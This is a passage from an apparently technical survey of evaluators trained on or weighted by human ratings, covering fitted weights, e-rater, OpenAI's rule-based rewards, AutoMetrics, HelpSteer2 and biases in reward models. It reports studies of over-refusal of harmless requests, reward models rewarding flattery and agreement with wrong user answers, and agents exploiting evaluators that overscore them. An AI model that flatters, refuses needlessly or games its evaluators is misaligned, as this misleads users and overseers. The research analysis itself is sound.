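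The weights matter less than one might expect. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions equal weights can replace regression weights with almost no loss of accuracy on the original data. He also showed that equal weights are more robust. Dawes and Corrigan had argued in 1974 that different formulas often produce similar results as long as each feature raises the score in all of them or lowers it in all of them.

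A small calculation shows why. Put all features on the same scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. If one formula has weights a and another has weights b, the correlation between their scores is

r = Σ aᵢbⱼrᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ × Σ bᵢbⱼrᵢⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j, and each sum runs over all pairs, including each feature with itself. For three features this gives:

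| Fitted weights | Replacement weights | Correlation between features | Correlation between the two scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

In the first row, one feature counts three times as much as another, but weighting them equally hardly changes the scores. Work that is good on one feature tends to be good on the others, so it scores well either way. Giving a feature the wrong sign distorts the scores far more. Equal weights also do badly when one feature matters much more than the rest and isn't correlated with them.

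Fitted weights are also less reliable in small samples, because regression fits the raters' noise as well as their policy. This is worst when two features overlap, such as the number of words and the number of sentences in an essay. The data can't show which feature should get the weight, so a few different ratings may shift most of it from one to the other. Equal weights avoid this because they don't depend on the ratings. As a compromise, developers can penalise large weights during fitting, as *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written literature surveys, does for its rubrics.

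*RUBAS* (2026) compared two ways of weighting criteria when training AI agents: one fixed set of hand-chosen weights, and weights that an LLM judge wrote for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by no more than a point. Tailoring the weights to each task brought no benefit, which is consistent with Wainer's result but isn't a direct test of it, because the fixed weights weren't equal.

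So developers should usually spend their effort on choosing good features and getting the sign of each weight right. The fitted weights, like the questions in an unstable tree, are poor evidence of what experts care about. But the choice of weights can still change the result for someone near the pass mark, because even when two sets of scores correlate at 0.98, a typical person's two scores differ by about 0.2 standard deviations.

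This robustness may be useful in practice. In a study that Clauser, Margolis and Clauser cite, formulas fitted to separate panels' ratings agreed closely, unlike the rules that separate panels of doctors wrote. Clauser and colleagues suggest that regression may be less sensitive to small differences between panels, though a handful of studies is too few to be sure.

### Essays and the length proxy

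E-rater, the Educational Testing Service's essay scorer, applies the method to writing. Burstein, Leacock and Swartz describe an early version in *Automated Evaluation of Essays and Short Answers*. For each essay question, they ideally wanted 265 essays that two people had scored from 1 to 6. Fifteen essays would have a score of 1, and there would be 50 for each of the other scores, so that the program had enough examples of weak and strong writing.

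E-rater measured sentence structure by counting types of clause, and organisation by looking for words such as "however" and places where a new argument seemed to begin. To measure vocabulary, it found the six training essays whose words were most similar to the new essay's and averaged their human scores, giving closer matches more weight. This feature was itself a small evaluator fitted to human scores. A stepwise regression then added features one at a time, keeping those that helped predict the human scores, and e-rater graded new essays with the resulting weighted sum.

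From February 1999, e-rater replaced one of the two human readers of each GMAT essay. It scored about 750,000 essays over about two years, and its score differed from the remaining reader's by more than one point on less than 3% of them. Two human readers differed by that much about as often. This is a lenient test on a six-point scale, because a program that gave every essay a 4 would be within one point of any reader who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

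Length is the best-known proxy in essay scoring. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser point out that writing experts are unlikely to judge an essay by its word count, but fluent writers, at least at school, tend to write longer essays. Suppose raters respond only to how well an essay develops its ideas, and that development correlates with length at 0.6. If the program can measure length but not development, regression will raise the predicted rating by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra length, even though the raters gave length no weight.

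A proxy like this can be harmless while the correlation holds, but it fails for students who make a strong case in 200 words or ramble for 800. Writers who know about it can also pad their essays. Proxies are also poor for teaching, because "write longer sentences" doesn't help a student much. Measuring development directly would solve the problem, since the regression could then weight it as the raters do.

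Later versions of e-rater measured more features, including grammar, spelling and word use. In *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, Zhang (2013) still listed argument, creativity and the truth of a writer's claims among the things such systems couldn't assess directly. She also warned that a system fitted to human scores can inherit the raters' biases. At the time, ETS combined e-rater's score with human ratings in its TOEFL test of English, but used it only to check human ratings in the GRE, a test for graduate admission. Language models can now assess many of the qualities on Zhang's list, though these assessments raise the problems of interpretation described earlier.

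### Rules that define a feature

A fitted sum has the same weakness as the router rubric, which could reward clear instructions for the wrong device. For the pneumonia patient, a bacterial culture is most useful if the doctor takes the sample early and before giving an antibiotic, which may kill the bacteria. A formula that awarded separate points for ordering a culture, ordering it early and ordering it before the antibiotic would give partial credit for a culture that came too late to be useful.

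Clauser, Margolis and Clauser describe a hybrid that avoids this. A rule sets one feature to 1 only if the examinee ordered the culture, did so within the first 8 hours of simulated time, and did so before the antibiotic. Regression then finds how much that feature counts. For four invented examinees:

| Culture ordered | Antibiotic ordered | Feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 2 | Hour 3 | 1 |
| Hour 5 | Hour 1 | 0 |
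| Hour 9 | Hour 10 | 0 |
| Never | Hour 1 | 0 |

If the fitted weight is 0.9, only the first examinee gets the 0.9 points.

In the hybrid, doctors write the criteria, since they can readily explain why a culture should come before an antibiotic. They may find it much harder to say how many points that order is worth compared with a prompt x-ray, so the weights are fitted to the ratings. A committee could also set the weights itself, and Wainer's result suggests the scores would often be similar.

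### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version of this hybrid for training chatbots, in which a language model checks the features. The researchers wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Human ratings had caused problems here. When ranking replies about self-harm, for example, some annotators preferred those with an American hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

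Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's policy into propositions, short statements such as "Response contains a short apology" that are either true or false of a reply. A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. Rules then group combinations of propositions into classes, from an ideal reply down to one with forbidden content. The formula uses 18 to 23 of these probabilities, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse firmly or refuse with sympathy, and adds the result to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness:

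total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φ is a probability and w its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 requests: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one that broke the policy. The rules gave the correct order. For each pair of replies in which one should rank higher, the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

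The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model gives a good refusal 1.0 and a judgmental one 1.4, and the only relevant proposition is that the reply is judgmental. If that proposition has a weight of −0.5, the judgmental reply's score falls to 0.9 and the loss is 1 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.9. With a weight of −2, the score falls to −0.6 and the loss is zero.

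The fitted weights therefore enforce an order that people had already written down, rather than capturing human ratings of whole replies. The researchers also marked which propositions were true of 518 replies and used those labels to improve the prompts for the language model that checks the propositions. The choice of model mattered too, with the largest getting 93.6% of the labels right and the next largest only 74.8%.

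They then trained chatbots with and without the method, and researchers who didn't know which chatbot had written each reply judged the results:

| Safety training | Replies that weren't unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only ratings of helpfulness | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings of safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

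F1 here combines the two percentages in the table instead of precision and recall. Mu and colleagues emphasise the gain from 91.7 to 97.1, but the chatbot with no safety training also scored higher than the one trained on human ratings, so F1 alone is a poor guide to safety. Their test on 790 unsafe requests from real users is more informative. According to the automated check based on the propositions, 69% of replies were safe from the chatbot with no safety training, compared with 96% from the one trained with rule-based rewards and 99.8% from the one trained on human ratings. Training with rule-based rewards produced slightly fewer safe replies than training on human ratings, but far fewer needless refusals.

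The result for human ratings also depended on which examples the annotators supplied. The first chatbot trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because too few examples showed a needless refusal with a low rating. The researchers added more low-rated examples of this kind before the comparison, but training on the revised data may still have made the chatbot more cautious.

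They also tried setting the weights by hand, in roughly even steps from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for forbidden content. These weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted ones. When multiplied by ten, they made the chatbot about as safe as human ratings did, with far fewer needless refusals. This is consistent with Wainer, because multiplying every weight by ten has no effect on a ranking if the weighted sum is the whole score. Here the sum is added to another score, so its size determines which score has more influence when the two conflict.

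#### What followed

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that the company had used the method since GPT-4 and planned to continue. It also says that the method is hard to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay. By August 2025 OpenAI had described a different reward for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each reply for helpfulness and for safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiply:

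reward = helpfulness × safety

There are no weights to fit, and helpfulness can't make up for a serious policy violation. A reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for following the policy gets 0 overall, whereas a plain average would give it 0.45.

Weighted sums remain common in training with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up separate verdicts with giving a language model all the criteria and having it give one overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with a sum, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the points by meeting easier ones. As an alternative, it considers grouping criteria that must all hold, much like the rule for the bacterial culture. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists rubric designers, preference data, correlations among the criteria and adjustments made during training as current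 sources of the weights.

### AutoMetrics

The methods so far need people to decide what to measure. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) automates that step as well. The researchers, from Stanford University and American Express, designed it for developers who have a new application and a few ratings, such as thumbs up or down, with no explanation of what users liked.

A language model first reads the task and some rated examples and generates 17 candidate evaluators. Ten are LLM judges that each apply one criterion, five apply a rubric, and two are tuned with examples or an optimised prompt. The system adds these to a bank of 48 existing measures, including reward models and formulas that compare a text with a reference. It then searches the bank for the 30 that seem most relevant and uses them all to score the rated examples.

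Fitting 30 weights to a few dozen ratings by ordinary regression would mostly fit noise. AutoMetrics instead uses partial least squares, which finds the weighted sum that varies most closely with the ratings:

w* = the w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)²

X holds the standardised scores from the candidate evaluators and y holds the ratings. In the simple version used here, each evaluator's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If three evaluators correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1, regardless of how strongly the evaluators correlate with each other. The system keeps the five evaluators with the largest weights and refits the weights. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight, since a higher score from a judge of quality should not lower the combined score.

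The final weights can be nearly equal. For product descriptions, the five evaluators' weights ranged from 15% to 26%, compared with 20% each under equal weighting. Given Wainer's result, most of the benefit probably comes from selecting the evaluators. Comparing the fitted weights with equal weights on the same five evaluators would test this.

#### Five tasks

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on simplified sentences, chatbot replies, product descriptions, code edits and travel plans. They compared it with an ordinary LLM judge given the human raters' instructions, and with ModernBERT-large, a small language model fine-tuned on the human ratings. The table shows each method's Kendall's tau with the human ratings, averaged over five runs. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B did the judging.

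| Task | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.076 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.039 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.054 |
| Code edits | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.049 |
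| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.223 |

AutoMetrics beat the ordinary judge in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the gains are small and many of the confidence intervals overlap. The fine-tuned model learned almost nothing on four of the tasks. It had to learn to recognise quality from the ratings alone, whereas AutoMetrics only had to choose among evaluators that could already do so to some extent. Even the best correlations are modest. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.382 means that AutoMetrics orders about 69% of pairs as people do, compared with 50% for guessing.

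The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to 33.4% over an LLM judge on product descriptions, but its results don't show that gain. On that task, tau rose by 107% with GPT-4o-mini (from 0.161 to 0.334) and by 40% with Qwen3-32B (from 0.272 to 0.382). The claimed figure may come from reading the score of 0.334 as a percentage gain. The conference version, by Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has the same claim and results. Percentages are also a poor summary here, because a small improvement on a tau near zero produces a large percentage. On code edits with Qwen3-32B, for example, tau rose by 480% but was still only 0.145.

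The failure on travel plans is more serious. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics had a tau of −0.034 (confidence interval ±0.17), so its ranking was no better than chance. It also did worse than both the ordinary judge and the fine-tuned model. There were only 37 plans for training. If 30 worthless and unrelated evaluators scored that many plans, the best of them would typically correlate with the ratings at about 0.37 by chance, and the system might well select it.

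Experiments on development data with Qwen3-32B support this explanation. With only the generated judges as candidates, tau on travel plans was 0.433. Adding the bank of existing measures lowered it to 0.329. Ryan and colleagues suspect that many of those measures are noisy on unfamiliar tasks and match a small sample by chance, so they leave out the bank by default when there are fewer than 80 ratings.

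The claim that AutoMetrics needs fewer than 100 ratings comes from a separate experiment on the three larger collections, which used from 5 to as many as 640 training examples. Agreement levelled off at about 80 examples, which is encouraging for cost but also means that collecting more ratings brought little improvement. The system also needs refitting when developers change the underlying model, because evaluators built with one model worked less well when run with another.

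#### Using the metric as a reward

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether AutoMetrics could guide improvements to an AI agent. They used the airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers and a program checks whether it succeeded. The agent attempted 25 training tasks eight times each. They fitted AutoMetrics to the program's results for those 200 attempts, using these results in place of human ratings. AutoMetrics dropped two evaluators with negative weights and kept three.

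An optimiser called GEPA then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score, using either AutoMetrics or the true verdicts as the reward. The agent's success rate on 25 new tasks, averaged over five trials, was:

| Reward | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No optimisation | 60% |
| True verdicts | 68% (±11 points) |
| AutoMetrics | 72% (±6 points) |

The paper concludes that AutoMetrics can match or exceed a verifiable reward. The improvement over the original agent was statistically significant, but the four-point lead over the true verdicts is one task in 25, well within the margin of error. GEPA changes only the agent's instructions. Reinforcement learning would change the model's parameters, giving the agent much more opportunity to find responses that the three evaluators score too highly.

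## Models trained directly on human ratings

A large model trained on ratings takes the work itself as input and learns its own features, unlike a decision tree or a weighted sum. If raters marked down enough support replies for failing to warn that settings would be deleted, the model could learn to penalise the router reply too, even though nobody had listed warnings as a criterion. But it could just as easily learn anything else that influenced the ratings, such as the raters' liking for bullet points.

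### Collecting the ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built the collection of rated responses that Li later used for decision trees. Over 95% of the prompts came from ChatGPT users who had shared their conversations online. A contractor recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States. The researchers didn't expect the annotators to know programming or languages other than English, so they removed non-English prompts and tried to remove those containing code. A model trained on these ratings therefore gets little evidence about what makes code good.

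Annotators read two responses to each prompt and rated them one after the other, from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Rating both helps annotators use the scale consistently, because a much better response should get a much higher rating. The table shows how closely annotators agreed in the first batches and in the finished collection, measured by quadratically weighted kappa.

| Attribute | What annotators assess | Kappa at first | Kappa at the end |
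| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | Relevant facts, without errors | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | Expertise needed to write it | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines. For example, annotators had not known whether a response should be coherent with earlier turns. The rest came from discarding ratings. At least three people rated each response, and two more were added if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed most. They also dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were still too far apart. They excluded about half of the annotations in total.

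Discarding outlying ratings raises kappa even if it makes the labels worse. Suppose three people rate the router reply 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness, and the 1 comes from the only person who noticed the missing warning. Two more people rate it 4 and 3. Keeping only the three closest ratings, all 4s, gives a label of 4, while the average of all five is 3.2. The remaining ratings agree perfectly, but the label no longer reflects the missing warning.

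HelpSteer2 still worked well for training. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and tested each version on RewardBench. The model scored 88.8 when trained on HelpSteer2, 73.9 with a dataset at least ten times as large, and 66.1 with the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also contained responses from newer and better models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra annotators.

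### Learning from ratings or from choices

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers called activations. Its final layer normally uses these to predict the next word. Developers replace that layer with one that computes a weighted sum of the activations, which is the score. Training adjusts the weights in this sum and usually the rest of the language model too.

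If the labels are ratings, training minimises the total squared error, as in linear regression. For HelpSteer2, the model has five outputs, one for each attribute. If the average human rating for helpfulness is 4.0 and the model predicts 3.4, that attribute adds 0.36 to the loss. The best prediction under this loss is the average rating. If half the raters would give a response 0 and half would give it 4, the model should predict 2, even though no rater would give it that rating.

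When the labels are choices between two responses, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the earlier example, a reward model gave the router reply 1.7 and a longer reply 1.2. The difference is 0.5, so the probability that a person prefers the router reply is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. Training uses the same log-loss as the decision trees, which for each pair is

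loss = −ln P(the response the person chose)

The loss is 0.47 if the person chose the router reply and 0.97 if they chose the longer one. Training raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the choice was less expected.

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.7 and 101.2 would fit the data equally well. A reward model could even add 5 points to every reply about routers, but not to replies about printers, without increasing its loss. As Wang and colleagues point out, Bradley-Terry scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Predicted ratings don't have this problem, but they depend on raters using the scale in the same way. A strict rater and a lenient one can still give the same label when they choose between two responses.

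Wang and colleagues also argue that rating verbosity separately helps a model distinguish length from quality. This is plausible, but the annotators' verbosity and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.06, so a model trained on the same people's choices might not have learned to reward length either.

Once trained, the model scores a new response without the annotators' guidelines. If annotators are told to ignore padding but reward it anyway, the model learns to reward it too.

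Some newer evaluators write out their reasoning before they choose. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same pairs, one that reasons first and one that answers immediately. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, the model that reasons first scored 98.3 and the other scored 90.9. On PandaLM, where people judged qualities such as clarity and formality, they agreed with the human labels 78.8% and 76.7% of the time, respectively. Reasoning seems to help mainly when there is an answer to work out. Some of the training labels came from GPT-4o or from a program that checked answers, so neither model learned only from people.

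#### Translation metrics

Translation researchers train evaluators on ratings too. COMET, which the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, trains a multilingual language model to predict the human score from the source sentence, the machine's translation and a reference translation. It can learn that two differently worded translations mean the same thing because, unlike RED, it doesn't depend on edit distances.

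Google's MetricX is similar but predicts how serious a translation's errors are, so a lower score is better. The 2025 version, MetricX-25, starts from the open model Gemma 3. It is trained on scores calculated from errors that raters marked and classified, and on overall scores that raters gave after highlighting the errors.

### What more raters add

The nine translators who provided the human standard for RED and BLEU also made it possible to measure the value of extra raters. Akiba and colleagues drew two separate panels of the same size at random, took each panel's median rank for every translation, and correlated the two sets of medians. If raters make independent errors and each panel averages its ratings, the expected correlation is

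r_k = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

where k is the number of raters per panel and r₁ is the correlation between two single raters.

| Raters per panel | Observed correlation | Expected for averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.946 | 0.918 |

The second rater helps most. The third seems to add almost nothing and the fourth adds more, a pattern the formula doesn't predict. This may be because the median of two or four ranks can fall halfway between two ranks, which gives a finer label than the median of three. The random choice of panels may also have contributed.

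Larger panels don't remove biases that all the raters share, and they cover fewer items for the same money. A budget of 4,000 ratings could cover 4,000 translations once or 1,000 four times. For a gold set, covering fewer items more reliably is usually better, because each label serves as the standard. The choice is less clear for training, because a model can average out some of the noise across many similar examples. NVIDIA's researchers chose several annotators per response because their early experiments suggested that agreement was crucial for training.

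### How raters' habits enter the model

A reward model can use any feature that helps predict people's choices, whether or not that feature makes a response better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used lists or similar formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices with formatting as its only feature would give the formatted response an extra ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points. That would outweigh the router reply's 0.5-point lead over a rival with lists.

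Researchers can also search for such habits without deciding in advance what to look for. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, did this for six preference collections. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text with a few features, then selected the features that predicted people's choices. In each collection, 5 to 10 concepts describable in plain language, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", accounted for much of the predictable signal in those choices.

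That finding covers only the signal that a model can predict from embeddings, which may miss important qualities such as correctness. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to seven collections and, for this reason, left out questions with objectively correct answers. Its features, of which about four were active for each pair, achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The table shows how some of these features changed a response's predicted chance of winning, controlling for length.

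| Feature of the response | Source of the choices | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Visitors to LMArena, a public chatbot comparison site | +19 |
| Refuses the request | Visitors to LMArena | −31 |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | Annotators for Community Alignment | −34 |
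| Slang or informal language | Reddit users | +7 |

Community Alignment annotators tended to disfavour responses that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since most of the annotators described their politics as centre or left. A reward model trained on these ratings might learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

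The researchers also tested whether a pattern in the labels affects the model trained on them. Many of the refusals on LMArena were appropriate responses to harmful requests. A reward model trained on the original choices picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and trained on the result, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

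#### Length, hedging and flattery

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they had a language model write a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, then expand the correct answer to almost three times its length. An evaluator with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The oldest reward model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones preferred it less often when it was long, probably because their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length and overcorrected.

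The models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a hedge. This fits the pattern Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, but it doesn't prove that the pattern caused the lower scores.

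To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly and added a wrong answer from the user to the prompt. The models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but it also picked the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, so any suggestion may have confused it. The clearest case of flattery is a newer model that agreed with 58% of the wrong suggestions and 99.6% of the right ones.

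To compare models with people more directly, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, more technical or more like a list, then asked three people to choose between each original and its rewrite. Across the five changes, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this is noise, since another panel of three would also disagree with the first on some pairs. Even so, LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were much closer to people on flattery. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

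#### When a habit is a real preference

Some of the formatting preferences in reward models match people's own. For lists, the reward models in that experiment disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so they had mostly learned what people like. Numbered steps also make some instructions easier to follow, such as those for resetting a router. Lambert describes training on preferences as largely about style and about tastes that are hard to quantify. If developers removed every effect of formatting from a reward model, they would also remove some of the preferences they had paid raters to provide.

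This defence works for lists, which people still prefer when the content stays the same, but not for a reward model that scores a wrong answer higher because the user suggested it. Even if raters like being agreed with, a developer who wants accurate answers shouldn't train on that preference. Similarly, the LMArena visitors who voted against refusals of harmful requests were probably expressing a real preference, but a developer can still decide not to adopt it.

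### What to do when raters disagree

Developers often use the majority label. This works well if most raters are right and make independent errors. If each of three raters has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time. But the majority label is less reliable than a single rater's when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater has only a 30% chance of noticing that the router reply lacks a warning, at least two of the three will notice it only 22% of the time.

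In expert adjudication, an expert decides the cases on which raters disagree. At least one of the three raters will notice the missing warning 66% of the time, and an expert who reads the comments can then recognise that the omission matters. This method suits questions of fact or policy, but it costs more and fails when all the raters make the same mistake. On matters of taste, it replaces several people's preferences with one expert's.

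A third option is to model the whole spread of opinion, so that the scores reflect disagreement. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the router reply to a rival. With a majority label, the router reply counts as the winner, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. If training instead uses all 100 choices, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which means a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points.

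Movva and colleagues estimated how much each annotator favoured lists or paragraphs. They found that 18% of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists. Learning an individual's weight for this one feature from up to 16 of their conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature that is fairly safe to personalise. Personalising for political views in the same way could give people only answers they already agree with.

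An LLM judge also has a spread of possible scores, because it assigns a probability to each score it could output. Suppose a judge gives two replies a 60% chance of a 7, with the remaining 40% on an 8 for the first reply and on a 5 for the second. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Asking the judge to reason before scoring often narrowed the spread and reduced this advantage. The spread reflects the model's uncertainty, which may not match the range of opinion among people.

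### Reading a judge's activations

Training a large model on ratings takes many labels and a lot of computation. An approach that needs less of both leaves an LLM judge unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts human labels from the judge's activations. The activations may contain useful information that the judge's verdict doesn't reflect.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with a probe trained on their activations, using LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The probe reached 84.6%, but always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so a probe could do well just by learning to prefer shorter answers. After the researchers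 removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels.

They also compared a simpler probe with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The probe has one weight per layer plus a constant, which makes 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. Both methods used the same 256 human labels. The table shows the average accuracy of four judges.

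| Benchmark | Judge's verdict | Probe | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar | 43.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| JudgeBench (length doesn't predict the label) | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 66.7% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Average | 55.0% | 63.4% | 72.4% |

On LLMBar, 256 labels were enough to train a useful probe, but fine-tuning on the same labels worked better. By contrast, the small language model that Ryan, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for AutoMetrics learned almost nothing on most tasks from fewer than 100 labels. But in another test of the probe, with 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, it reached 75.3%, compared with 65.9% after full fine-tuning and 70.0% for the original judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting it, and much of the drop in score came from the safety questions, so better settings might have changed the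 result.

The labels also have to come from the kind of work that the probe will judge. A probe fitted on LLMBar lost 29 percentage points when the researchers applied it to RewardBench 2. They suggest first checking how well length alone predicts the human labels. If length predicts them less than about 75% of the time, averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders is usually enough and needs no labels.

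Probes didn't help when judges scored single answers against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees only one answer can't prefer it to another for being longer or coming first. But in these tests, both the judges' scores and the probes' predictions had almost no correlation with the human scores. The judges may not have been able to assess the answers, which were in Indian languages, so the result is weak evidence for their explanation.

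Researchers can also use a reward model's activations to reduce a known bias. Fein and colleagues compared a model's average activations for long and short correct answers, then removed the difference from its calculations. This reduced the length bias in both directions, and the same method reduced the penalty for hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The method didn't work for flattery, because making the models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with right ones or caused other problems.

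Most probes are no easier to interpret than the models they are applied to. *SparseRM* (2025) tries to improve on this by fitting its score to sparse features, which have short plain-language descriptions. For a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most prominent features supposedly concerned whether a statement was correct. One of these is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", which fits well, but another is described as "Concluding or summarizing statements". As with the essay features labelled "cohesion strength", people would need to look at examples before trusting the description.

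## Comparing the sources on the same work

An evaluator's agreement with people depends partly on the work being scored and on the raters, so comparing a correlation from medicine with one from essay scoring can't show which source gives the better standard. A fairer test is to score the same work by standards from different sources. The longest series of such tests comes from the simulated patient cases in the American medical licensing exam.

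### Fitted weights and written rules in medicine

In 1997 Clauser, Margolis, Clyman and Ross scored examinees' handling of simulated patients both with a regression formula fitted to doctors' ratings and with if/then rules that doctors had stated. The formula's scores generally correlated more strongly with the ratings. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, who review this research in Drasgow, don't give the correlations, so the difference could be large or small. The comparison also favored the formula, because regression is designed to match the ratings.

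By 2010 the rules had improved, probably because of better interviews with the doctors, and Harik and colleagues found little difference between the two methods.

Scores may also depend on which panel of doctors sets the standard. In 2000 Clauser, Harik and Clyman fitted formulas to the ratings of three independent panels, and the choice of panel added only modestly to measurement error. In 2013 Harik, Clauser, Murray and colleagues compared scores based on different panels' rules for tasks from the same exam, and found that they correlated only moderately. The panels may have had different policies, or similar policies that became different rules when someone helped them write the rules.

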